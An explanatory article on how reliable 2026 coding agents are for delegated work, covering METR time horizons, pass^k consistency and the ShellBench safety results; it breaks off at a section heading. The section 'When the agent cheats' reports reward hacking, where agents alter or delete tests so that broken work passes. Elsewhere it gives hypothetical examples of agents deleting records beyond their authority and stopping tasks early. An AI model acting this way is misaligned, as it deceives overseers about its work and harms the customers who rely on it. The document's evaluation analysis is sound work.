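# How reliable frontier coding agents are, and what that means for delegating work to them

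## What it means to call a coding agent as reliable as an employee

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to act on a computer as well as answer questions. It edits files, runs commands and sends messages, reads the results, and continues until it finishes or gives up. In 2026 the leading agents worked for hours or days on a single assignment, and some of the people who build and use them began comparing them to colleagues. The comparison matters because a company usually gives an engineer it hires a login, access to the code and, before long, the ability to change the product that customers are using.

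### One bug, from report to release

Suppose an online shop is charging some customers twice. A manager asks an agent to find the bug in the shop's repository (the store of the program's code and its history), fix it and release the fix. The language model inside the agent can only produce text, but some of that text is requests to do things like open a file or run tests. A separate program, called the harness, carries out each request and passes the result back to the model, which then writes its next request. The harness also supplies the model's instructions and determines which tools the model has. After a few dozen rounds, the agent has found the payment code, reproduced the double charge, changed several lines, rerun the tests and pushed a new version to the live site.

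A coding agent's reliability depends a good deal on its harness, though people tend to credit or blame only the model. Codex is OpenAI's coding harness. *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, describes a change to Codex that lets the model keep notes when a session outgrows the amount of text it can take in at once. The model can also search earlier parts of the session, so it can still find the reason a previous fix failed.

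Safety depends on the harness too. OpenAI has an internal benchmark of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehavior, where a lower score is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored 22.0% without Auto-review, a Codex safeguard that can deny an agent's actions, and 4.3% with it. A reliability figure therefore describes a model and its harness together, and a company that puts the same model in a different harness may get a different figure.

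The manager also has to give the agent permissions. These are the actions a system lets the agent take, such as reading the repository, writing to it, releasing a new version, and perhaps querying the customer database, because the double charges show up there. The agent's authority is what the manager has allowed it to do, which may be much less. If the agent finds the bug and then deletes the duplicate payment records to tidy up, it has exceeded its authority, even if every system involved accepts the command. The manager never told it not to delete the records, but most employees wouldn't need to be told. Payroll clerks, for example, can open everyone's salary file, and this works because they mostly leave the files alone.

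### What the developers and their customers claim

OpenAI made the most direct claim about trust when it told users at Astra's launch that "you can delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment." It backed this with a test of whether the model stays within its authorized target. The claim is relative to earlier models, so it doesn't establish how much confidence users should have in absolute terms. OpenAI also describes conduct that a manager would welcome in a junior colleague. It says Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, continues with work that doesn't depend on the reply, and waits for input on consequential decisions. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, judged that the model brought agents closer to doing complex professional work alone and raised questions about how safely anyone could deploy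 them.

Two more flagship models followed in November: Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic on the 9th and GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI on the 17th, according to a roundup from TecAdmin (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that works on ambiguous problems for days, "questions and verifies its own work," and flags results that don't reproduce. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* is more modest on this point. It offers Astra "for your hardest projects" and leads with the quality and cost of its documents and code. Those claims are about the work product and don't establish whether a manager can leave the agent alone while it works.

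The plainest comparison to an employee comes from a customer. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* takes its headline from a remark about Fable 5.2 by Tom Pritchard, a staff engineer at the e-commerce company Shopify. At many software companies, staff engineer is a rank above senior engineer. Silas Alberti, head of research at Cognition, which makes an agent called Devin, had made a more limited claim in July. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), he calls Fable 5 the first Claude model he would trust to leave running overnight. GitHub's product chief, Mario Rodriguez, was more careful, speaking in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* of "a future" in which developers hand ambitious work to agents and trust the results.

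These people know what good engineering looks like, so their impressions are some evidence. They are also customers and partners whose praise the developers chose to publish, and Cognition sells a product that runs on these models. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks the testimonials in Anthropic's launch material are AI-written, though he finds the recent ones more substantial than earlier ones. The bigger problem is that nobody quoted says how many jobs they delegated or how many went wrong.

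Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that early users of GPT-6.2 ran into unproductive loops, tasks that ended too soon and confusing responses, despite the model's impressive benchmark results. OpenAI responded that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, but conceded that the experience could still get better.

"Employee-level" has no agreed definition, and the speakers above use it to mean different things. Pritchard describes going back and forth with the model for a few turns before telling it to go ahead, so a human expert has approved the plan. Alberti is talking about a machine that works while everyone is asleep. Epoch AI uses another standard when it tests models on its own staff's work. Employees also vary, and a sensible manager wouldn't give someone in their first week the same job with the same instructions as someone who has worked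 on the codebase for ten years.

### Capability, reliability and safety

People use the word "trust" to cover capability, reliability and safety, which are separate properties. An agent is capable of a job if it can do the job at least once. It is reliable if it does the job nearly every time and people can predict where it will fail. It is safe if it does no serious harm, even when it fails or someone misleads it.

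Launch demonstrations are nearly always evidence of capability. TechRadar reports that one of Anthropic's engineers asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, and that over eight days more than 1,000 agents wrote, tested and reviewed code until they had one that boots. That's remarkable, but a manager can't predict from one run how the next ten such projects would go.

The usual measure of reliability is a success rate, the share of single attempts at a set of tasks that meet the grading standard. This rate can understate what an agent is capable of. OpenAI reports that on SRE-Bench, a test in which models work out how a program functions without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Astra could therefore solve almost every task, but a user who ran it once would have failed to get a correct solution about one time in eight.

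GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the same test look quite different. It solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If it had an equal and independent 55.9% chance on every task, four attempts would have solved 1 − 0.441^4, or about 96% of them. Sol's failures must therefore be concentrated on particular tasks, and it failed nearly a third of the tasks four times in a row. Concentrated failures are easier to manage than random ones, because a manager who learns which jobs an agent can't do will stop assigning them. If an agent fails one time in eight at random, the manager can't predict which jobs will fail, so somebody has to check everything.

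A stricter measure counts only the questions an agent answers correctly on every attempt. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra did this for 62.5% of the questions on AA-AnalystAgent, a test of analysis with real spreadsheets and reports, over five attempts. If it missed each of the other 37.5% only once in five attempts, its average score on a single attempt would be 92.5%. If it missed them every time, the average would be 62.5%. The figure therefore doesn't show whether the agent is like an analyst who occasionally slips on many questions or one who always fails on more than a third of them.

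Some benchmark percentages include credit for partly completed tasks, so they aren't success rates. The 72.6% that OpenAI reports for Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, is one such score. Half a bug fix may earn half the points there, but it would be worth very little to an employer. By contrast, Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, gives a zero on its main measure to any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, according to IBTimes UK.

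Even a strict success rate doesn't measure safety unless the grader checks for it. Suppose two agents fail to fix the double charge. One reports that it couldn't reproduce the bug and stops, while the other releases a change that breaks every payment on the site. Each counts as one failure. A third agent might fix the bug and pass all the tests but copy customer records somewhere they shouldn't be, and still count as a success.

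### What an employer relies on

People often make mistakes at work, but employers still delegate to them, partly because employers rely on more than a low error rate. A good employee asks when unsure, reports anything they break, ideally before a customer does, and stays within their authority, including limits nobody wrote down. Employees are also accountable, because their boss can ask for an explanation and they have a reputation and a salary to lose.

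A success rate measures none of these four directly. If the grader sees only the finished work, an agent that stops to ask a question gets nothing, just like one that guesses wrong, while a lucky guess gets full marks, so the benchmark rewards guessing. Honest reporting also needs its own test. OpenAI tests for a related fault, inaccurate claims by a model about its own capabilities, on which Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2% (lower is better). That's encouraging, but overstating one's abilities is a different fault from hiding a broken release. Ending a task early, as Keverenge describes, could do real damage if the manager goes home believing that the fix is live. Testing whether an agent stays within its authority requires a grader who inspects what the agent did along the way.

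Answerability is harder to assess because it isn't a behavior that a test could reveal. An agent can produce an explanation when asked, but it has no job to lose, and responsibility falls on the manager who delegated the work or the company that sold the agent.

A fair objection is that employers don't simply trust employees either. TechRadar's *How far can AI coding agents go independently?*, an opinion piece by the product head of the software vendor Gearset, points out that new engineers don't get unrestricted access on day one, and that even an experienced engineer's changes are tested and reviewed before release. Much of an employee's apparent reliability therefore comes from the process around them. The piece proposes putting agents through the same process and giving them more responsibility as they earn it. Gearset has an interest in selling such controls, but the argument holds regardless.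 Gearset's own survey also suggests that software teams already trust AI more to build software (82%), such as writing the fix in the double-charge example, than to release it (58%).

### How small errors compound

Long jobs require each step to be more reliable, because there are more chances to go wrong. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and all n steps of a job must be right, its chance of completing the job correctly is p^n. That is about 36% for 20 steps at 95% each (0.95^20), and about 61% for 50 steps at 99% each (0.99^50). To finish a 50-step job correctly 99% of the time, the agent would need to get about 99.98% of its steps right.

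The arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and that nobody repairs them. Both assumptions are wrong for real agents, and the second is badly wrong. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right has about a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error, and Anthropic's operating-system project must have taken far more steps than that. The project worked because agents tested and reviewed the code along the way.

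The formula can also include repair. If e is the chance of an error at each step and r is the chance that the agent fixes it before it does damage, the chance of a clean job is (1 − e(1 − r))^n. An agent that errs on 5% of its steps but catches four errors in five has an effective error rate of 1%, and its chance of finishing the 20-step job rises from 36% to about 82%. Catching mistakes may therefore matter as much as avoiding them, so Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 verifies its own work would be important if true.

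The steps also aren't independent, which is less reassuring. An agent that misreads the bug report may write the wrong fix and then a test that confirms it, so the test doesn't catch the error. When errors cluster like this, more jobs finish without errors than p^n predicts for the same average error rate per step, but the failed jobs have errors throughout. When the agent repairs a mistake also matters. A wrong edit to the payment code wastes a few minutes of computing if the agent catches it before release. After release, customers have lost money, and correcting the code doesn't undo the harm.

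## METR's time horizons: how long a task agents can finish, and how often

If errors accumulate over a long job, an agent's success rate should fall as its tasks get longer. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures how fast it falls. METR gives its results in human working hours, which is probably why people so often cite them when comparing agents to employees.

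*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long humans typically take on tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should complete about half the tasks it attempts that take a skilled person two hours. Its 80% horizon is shorter, because that is the task length at which the model should succeed four times in five.

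A time horizon measures how long a task takes a human, not how long an agent can work alone, so the name misleads people. METR explains on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that when agents succeed, they typically finish several times faster than a human would. So the eight days Anthropic's agents spent on an operating system don't show that those agents have an eight-day horizon. A thousand one-hour math problems don't make a 1,000-hour task either, since a thousand people could do one each. METR is interested in work that is harder to split up, such as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals another problem.

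### From human hours to a curve

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a clear goal and a result that a computer can grade. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. When METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

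METR then puts each model in a harness, adjusts the setup on a few practice tasks, and runs the agent six independent times on every task in a larger set. Each run continues until the agent finishes or reaches a limit on time or on the amount of text it can process. This gives METR a list of successes and failures, each paired with the human time for that task.

METR then fits a logistic curve to the list, which is an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. The formula is

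P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where P(t) is the predicted chance of success at a task that takes a human time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. The same curve can also be written with logarithms:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β × (ln h − ln t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. Each doubling of the task's length therefore divides the odds by the same number, 2^β. Fitting the curve means finding the h and β that best match the agent's record. The horizon for any other success rate q follows from them:

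h_q = h × ((1 − q) / q)^(1/β)

For the 80% horizon, the fraction in the large brackets is 0.2 / 0.8, or one quarter.

The curve gives an average over tasks of a given length, so an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance on each two-hour task. METR reports that on tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon doesn't show which tasks fall into which group. It is also little help in judging how reliably an agent can repeat a job, which a later test, ShellBench, measures with pass^k, the share of tasks on which all k attempts succeed.

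### The update of November 2026

METR's original chart, from March 2025, showed that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR published a revised version, TH1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170. In that version, the horizon doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023 and every 89 days for those released since 2024.

By then the tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models well. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that February. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and it's hard to find the limit of a model's ability without tasks it usually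 fails. METR's David Rein warned on Twitter that the measurement was "extremely noisy." In May METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR then introduced a new task set, TH2. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November and covers public models and the abilities that matter for AI research. The new set includes tasks that should take humans far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. The doubling time is now about 3.6 months (roughly 110 days). That is between METR's two January figures, so it is weak evidence for either a recent speed-up or a slowdown,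 particularly since the tasks have changed.

The growth rate is more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) notes that METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, even though people vary and some tasks have few or no successful human attempts. When ErnestScribbler varied the treatment of the human times, the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon could really be 7 hours or 37.

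It makes sense that the trend holds up better. If METR's human times are all too long by the same proportion, so is every model's horizon, and the growth rate doesn't change. An error that grows with task length would distort the trend. For example, METR may have used stronger people on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and asked METR for the data.

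METR's method also leaves failed human attempts out of its estimates of task length. If three engineers try a task, two give up, and the third finishes in four hours, it counts as a four-hour task, though most engineers would apparently need longer. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, accounting for such failures raises the models' horizons by 28–47%, so not all the errors in METR's method overstate what agents can do.

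The update's results on judgment are much less impressive. In one task, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful, though METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

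Feedback is probably part of the explanation. An agent fixing a bug can run the tests, see that they fail and try again, but an agent designing an evaluation has no such test, and the designers of an evaluation may not discover for months that it measured the wrong thing. The same difficulty affects training. Developers have made large gains in coding and math through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, but this works best where a computer can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluations, welcomed METR's more creative tasks and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on them. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

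The same problem arises in ordinary software jobs. An agent gets plenty of feedback while it looks for the cause of a double charge. But when it decides whether to release the fix on a Friday evening, or whether to refund customers before the finance team has looked at the records, it gets almost no feedback until the decision has had its effect.

### What a 99% horizon might look like

Few employers would be happy with someone who finished only half their assignments, or even four in five. Before delegating work to an agent, they'd want to know which jobs it almost never gets wrong. METR doesn't report horizons at 95% or 99%, but the values implied by its curve are easy to calculate from its formula.

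Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The newsletter Faster, Please! predicted in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* that even this record wouldn't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. They have reason to hesitate, since the model is still expected to fail about one in five tasks at its 80% horizon.

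On METR's curve, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes would have a 95% horizon of about 29 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes. It would fail about one in a hundred tasks that take a person 4 minutes. To calculate this, start with the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon, which is 5.16. On the curve, that ratio equals 4^(1/β), where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, so β is about 0.84. The odds of success are 19 to 1 at 95% and 99 to 1 at 99%, so the corresponding horizons are 16 hours divided by 19^(1/β) and by 99^(1/β).

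Nobody should plan around those four minutes, because small changes to the inputs have large effects:

| Inputs to the curve | 95% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview: 50% at 16 h, 80% at 3 h 6 min | 29 min | 4 min |
| The same, but with 80% at 4 h | 51 min | 10 min |
| The same as the first row, but with 50% at 32 h | 13 min | 50 sec |
| Claude Opus 4.5: 50% at 4 h 49 min, 80% at 27 min | 2 min | 7 sec |

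The second row uses Naam's figure for Mythos Preview. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the model's 80% horizon on METR's chart as 4 hours, which more than doubles the estimated horizon at 99% reliability.

METR put the 50% horizon at 16 hours *or more*, so the third row assumes it is really 32 hours and leaves the 80% horizon unchanged. The model is now better at long tasks and no worse at three-hour ones. But the curve through the two points is flatter, so the formula gives the model a lower success rate on very short tasks, and its 99% horizon falls below a minute. There's no reason to think that getting better at long tasks would make an agent worse at very short ones.

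The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports both horizons for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, on METR's original task set. They imply an even stranger 99% horizon of about seven seconds, probably because the curve doesn't describe very easy tasks well.

Any smooth curve assumes something about success rates between and beyond the measured points. A simple model in which an agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task would give different answers. If that model matches Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, its 99% horizon is about 8 minutes. Its 50% horizon would be below 10 hours, while METR's figure is at least 16, so it isn't a better description overall. But it shows that models can agree on the 80% horizon and still differ widely on the 99% horizon.

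Some agents' results don't follow the logistic curve closely either. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* notes that two model families were more accurate on tasks of 8 to 16 hours than on tasks of 2 to 4 hours. The curve can only slope downward, so it can't show this rise. GPT models mostly got worse as tasks got longer. The commenter suspects that heavy training on automatically checkable tasks has weakened the link between length and difficulty, which is plausible but unproven.

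METR gives several reasons for not measuring the 99% horizon directly. The most basic is that doing so would require many more tasks, and very short ones. If an agent fails 1% of the time, six runs at each of 20 tasks would produce about one failure on average, which is too few to estimate the failure rate.

Faulty tasks would also distort the results more at 99% reliability. If 1 task in 50 has a broken grader that rejects correct answers, a perfect agent scores 98% and has no 99% horizon. When METR moved to TH1.1, it removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and changed another 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat. The human times for long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that were eight hours or longer.

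METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, since the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. That would be good news for employers, but nobody knows how long those horizons are now, because 80% is the highest success rate for which a horizon has been measured. On tasks of about three hours, Mythos Preview still failed roughly one attempt in five.

### When the agent cheats

Agents sometimes earn credit for a task without doing it, which researchers call reward hacking. If the grader only checks that a program passes its tests, for example, an agent can change the tests. METR looks for this with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the scores.

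In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon at 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the leading models would take more than 16 months to improve that much.

METR didn't regard these figures as robust. It had already warned that its measurements became unreliable above 16 hours, and two of the figures are far above that. They come from extending the curve well past the length of the tasks that could have tested it.

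The right figure depends on the question. An agent that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting every such run as a failure can understate its ability. But if a manager asked an agent to fix the double charge and got a release with the failing test deleted, they would call that a failure, and probably a worse one than usual, because the agent made the broken code look finished. For delegation, 11.3 hours is the most relevant of the three figures, but even it is only right if the reviewers caught all the cheating.

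### Clean tasks and real jobs

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, largely because the tasks are so unrealistic. He takes much of his case from METR's own paper, which lists systematic differences between its tasks and real ones. A computer can grade every METR task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be and how much they depend on value judgments. The agent doesn't have to coordinate or compete with anyone. Few tasks require it to use a scarce resource efficiently, and very few punish mistakes.

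That last difference matters most for an agent with access to a live system. In a METR task, an agent can usually break something, notice, and fix it without lowering its final score. In the online shop, breaking the payment page and then fixing it could lose ten minutes of sales.

Lee adds that workplace tasks are connected to other tasks, and their goals often change along the way. Sometimes it isn't clear what needs doing, and people may disagree afterward about whether the job went well. Naam thinks this gives benchmarks a built-in selection bias, because people who need mechanically gradable tasks will choose tidy ones. He blames this more on the need for mechanical grading than on METR, which he credits with understanding the gap and working to reduce it.

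METR concedes most of this. It says its tasks are much "cleaner" than most economically valuable work, and that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original paper. In later work, it found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of using an automatic score. It also says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do a professional's eight-hour day. METR compares its human workers to new hires or freelance contractors, who don't know the project and have to work everything out from the instructions, so someone who already knows the code could often finish much sooner.

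A manager who judges a task by how long it would take their own engineer can underestimate its length on METR's scale. Suppose the shop's payment engineer could fix the double charge in 30 minutes and a competent stranger would need three hours. On METR's scale this is a three-hour task, right at the edge of an agent's range if its 80% horizon is three hours. Using the engineer's 30 minutes would make it look comfortably within that range. The agent may also lack information that the engineer has and that isn't in any task description, such as that the finance team needs the duplicate records for its audit.

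METR responds to the charge that measuring time horizons is meaningless by arguing that the trend seems to carry over to other domains. It found similar exponential growth there, though the horizons themselves differed a lot, and it expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. That's a reasonable defense of the chart as a record of progress, but a manager can't use it to convert a horizon on METR's tasks into one for their own tasks.

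Early evidence from inside a developer suggests that the difference is large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents at the company succeeded in October on 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. METR's results do show that agents can now complete difficult technical tasks that were far beyond them two years ago, so Witkin goes too far in dismissing the results. But the 80% horizon of three hours was measured on tidy tasks in which mistakes rarely have serious consequences, and a manager should expect a lower success rate on three-hour jobs in a real codebase until someone has measured it there.

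## ShellBench: the same task run three times

METR runs each agent several times on every task, but combines all the attempts into one curve to estimate a time horizon. A manager who has watched an agent fix a double charge would also want to know whether it would fix the same bug if it started over. The two standard measures of this are pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the share on which all k succeed.

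If an agent has the same chance p of completing a task each time, and its attempts are independent, the expected values for that task are

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A benchmark averages over its tasks both the agent's chance of succeeding at least once in a set number of attempts and its chance of succeeding every time. With one attempt, both averages equal the ordinary success rate, written pass@1, but they can differ widely with more. An agent with an 80% chance on a task has a 99.2% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only a 51.2% chance of succeeding all three times.

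Whether pass@k or pass^k is the better measure depends on how much harm a failed attempt does. Suppose three agents each write a fix for the double charge in their own copy of the code, and good tests identify the one that works. The two bad fixes do almost no harm, so pass@3 is the right measure. But if an agent issues refunds to customers every day, each refund has to be right, so the shop needs a measure closer to pass^k.

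### A hundred chores in messy folders

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for agents doing everyday personal chores on a computer, such as choosing a restaurant or replying to a clinic. The results therefore don't give a success rate for professional work or for fixing bugs. They are still relevant to coding agents, because developers also use these models for code, and two of the harnesses, Codex and Claude Code, are coding harnesses.

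The researchers grouped more than 10 million anonymized requests to AI assistants by similarity, and developers built 100 tasks around the common kinds. Each task has a short request, typically about 43 words, and a workspace with a median of 188 files. Many of the files are irrelevant or out of date, and some workspaces contain phishing emails. Two people checked each workspace, and two senior reviewers had to accept the finished task. An automated review also considered difficulty, using trial runs by two of the models, so the pass rates don't estimate what share of ordinary requests an agent can handle.

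On 90 of the tasks, an AI judge grades the result against a list of criteria. There are 340 criteria for correctness and 381 for safety, such as not revealing private information in an email. Code tests grade the other 10 tasks. A run passes only if it meets every criterion.

ShellBench covered 59 combinations of twelve models and five harnesses, with one pairing left out. Each combination attempted all 100 tasks three times at each of three effort levels (settings for how much the model reasons before it acts). That makes 53,100 runs, all between 7 and 20 November 2026.

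In one task, the agent has to find a restaurant where four friends can have dinner that evening. A saved web page lists one place as open, but according to an email it has closed for a private party. Another has a table, but at its other branch. One guest can't eat shellfish and another can't eat sesame. The agent has to write a short note that names one restaurant, explains why the near-misses won't work, and lists the files that settled the budget and timing. Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right restaurant but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because they didn't name all the required files.

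### Half the tasks every time, a quarter never

GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score. It passed 62.5% of attempts, 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts, and 48.8% of tasks all three times. These figures count a task separately for each harness and effort level.

Astra passed 48.8% of the tasks in all three runs, 26.3% in one or two, and 24.9% in none. If it had an equal and independent 62.5% chance of passing each task, it would have passed about 24.4% (0.625^3) in all three runs and failed about 5.3% (0.375^3) in all three. Its failures must therefore cluster on particular tasks, as GPT-5.6 Sol's did on SRE-Bench.

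Astra passed 75% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts, and 49% in all three. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes this as a score of 75% in one test that dropped to 49% when the test was repeated. The gap comes from the two ways of scoring, not from Astra getting worse with repetition.

The tasks Astra passes every time are the best candidates for delegation, but three successes are weak evidence of a low failure rate. An agent that passes a task only 37% of the time will still pass all three runs about one time in 20. To be 95% confident that an agent fails a task less than 1% of the time, a manager would need to see about 300 successes in a row.

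Retrying tasks that Astra never passes is mostly a waste of money. The manager can instead do the task, give it to someone else, or change the instructions or the harness.

The tasks whose results varied between runs are the most troublesome, because a good trial run can mislead the manager. Astra passed about 52% of its attempts at these tasks. Retrying helps, but only if someone can tell a good result from a bad one. Tests may be enough to check a bug fix. To check the dinner note, a person would have to go through the emails and receipts, which is most of the work the agent was supposed to save.

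A manager doesn't know in advance which kind of task they have, but they can learn a lot from one trial. Astra's three rates imply that after passing a task once, it has about an 86% chance of passing it on the next attempt, compared with about 23% after failing once. A trial is more useful for a chore that comes up every week in nearly the same form than for a bug, which a team rarely needs to fix twice.

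Models with almost the same success rate can differ in consistency. Meta's Muse Wonder Full passed 47.4% of single attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 47.0%, but Opus passed 29.4% of tasks all three times, compared with 26.0% for Muse.

The harness made little difference on average. Average scores by harness ranged from 42.9% in Claude Code to 45.2% in OpenClaw, while average scores by model ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%. But the harness can matter a good deal for a particular model. Astra passed 54.7% of tasks all three times in Codex and 37.7% in Claude Code.

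### Correct work that fails on safety

Of the 53,100 runs, 15.7% failed at least one safety criterion. Among the runs that met every correctness criterion, 9.9% (2,589 runs) still failed at least one safety criterion. A benchmark that checked only correctness would have counted those runs as successes.

| Model | Single attempts passed | Tasks passed all three times | Runs failing a safety criterion |
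|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 9.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 7.5% | 24.4% |

The three leading models failed on safety least often, so capability and safety go together to some extent. But Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed nearly as many attempts as the leaders and failed on safety about twice as often as Astra. Part of that gap comes from runs that left no files and so failed every criterion. Without those runs, Carbon's rate is 15.8% and Astra's is 9.1%, still a large difference for two models with similar success rates.

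Some of the failures would be serious at work. In one task, the agent has to reconcile freight charges, and 40.3% of submissions recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. At the online shop, this mistake would create the kind of problem the manager had asked the agent to fix.

Other safety failures are closer to incomplete answers. One criterion requires a plan to make sure someone collects a child from school, and 79.5% of submissions failed it. An answer that doesn't mention the pickup fails, even if nothing in it would disrupt the pickup. Koc and colleagues judged that an agent can fail six of the ten most-failed safety criteria, among the tasks they plan to release, just by not mentioning something. Forgetting a child is bad, but it needs a different remedy from leaking a bank record. The grades are pass or fail, so they don't measure how severe a failure is.

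### How much to trust the grades

The judge is GPT-6.1 Sol, which is also one of the models in the test. People graded a sample of single criteria without seeing its verdicts, and it agreed with them on 89.9% of the 278 decisions that had a human verdict. That's decent for one criterion, but a task typically has seven or eight, and one wrong verdict can change the grade for the whole run. Nobody checked how often it graded whole submissions correctly. The top three models are only 1.1 percentage points apart, so even a slight preference by the judge for its own answers could change their order.

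The judge isn't fully consistent either. In a separate check, it graded 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly and gave six of them both a pass and a fail. This matters especially for pass^3, because an agent could do equally good work three times and still get different grades. Inconsistent grading may therefore explain some of the 26.3% of tasks on which Astra's results changed.

The judge's overall safety failure rate could be about right even though many of its individual failure verdicts are wrong. People confirmed only 10 of the 17 safety failures in the sample, compared with 81 of 84 passes. But the judge passes individual safety criteria 94% of the time, so even a small share of wrong passes adds up to many missed failures. If the sample is representative, these missed failures roughly cancel out the false alarms. People checked only 17 failures, so the estimate is uncertain.

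The requirement to name sources also lowers the scores. Without it, Astra's pass rate rises from 62.5% to 70.5%. Removing the criteria about out-of-date information as well raises it to 74.7%. Readers can reasonably discount some of the missing citations, since most people who ask for a restaurant mainly want a recommendation. Reliance on old information is harder to discount, because an agent that uses an old file about the shop's payment system could easily write the wrong fix.

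Agents seem to leave things out often more generally. Rubio-Licht reports OpenClaw's finding that 51% of failures involved omitted information, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected it. Telling agents to check their drafts against the request might fix some of this, though ShellBench didn't test that.

Some of the researchers also have a conflict of interest. Koc works at the OpenClaw Foundation, and he and five coauthors maintain OpenClaw, the harness with the highest average score. Its lead over the next harness, Pi, is only about a hundredth of a percentage point, which would be little reason to manipulate the results. The researchers also reported that OpenClaw fell from first to fourth when they removed the criteria on sources and out-of-date information.

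### Four dimensions of reliability

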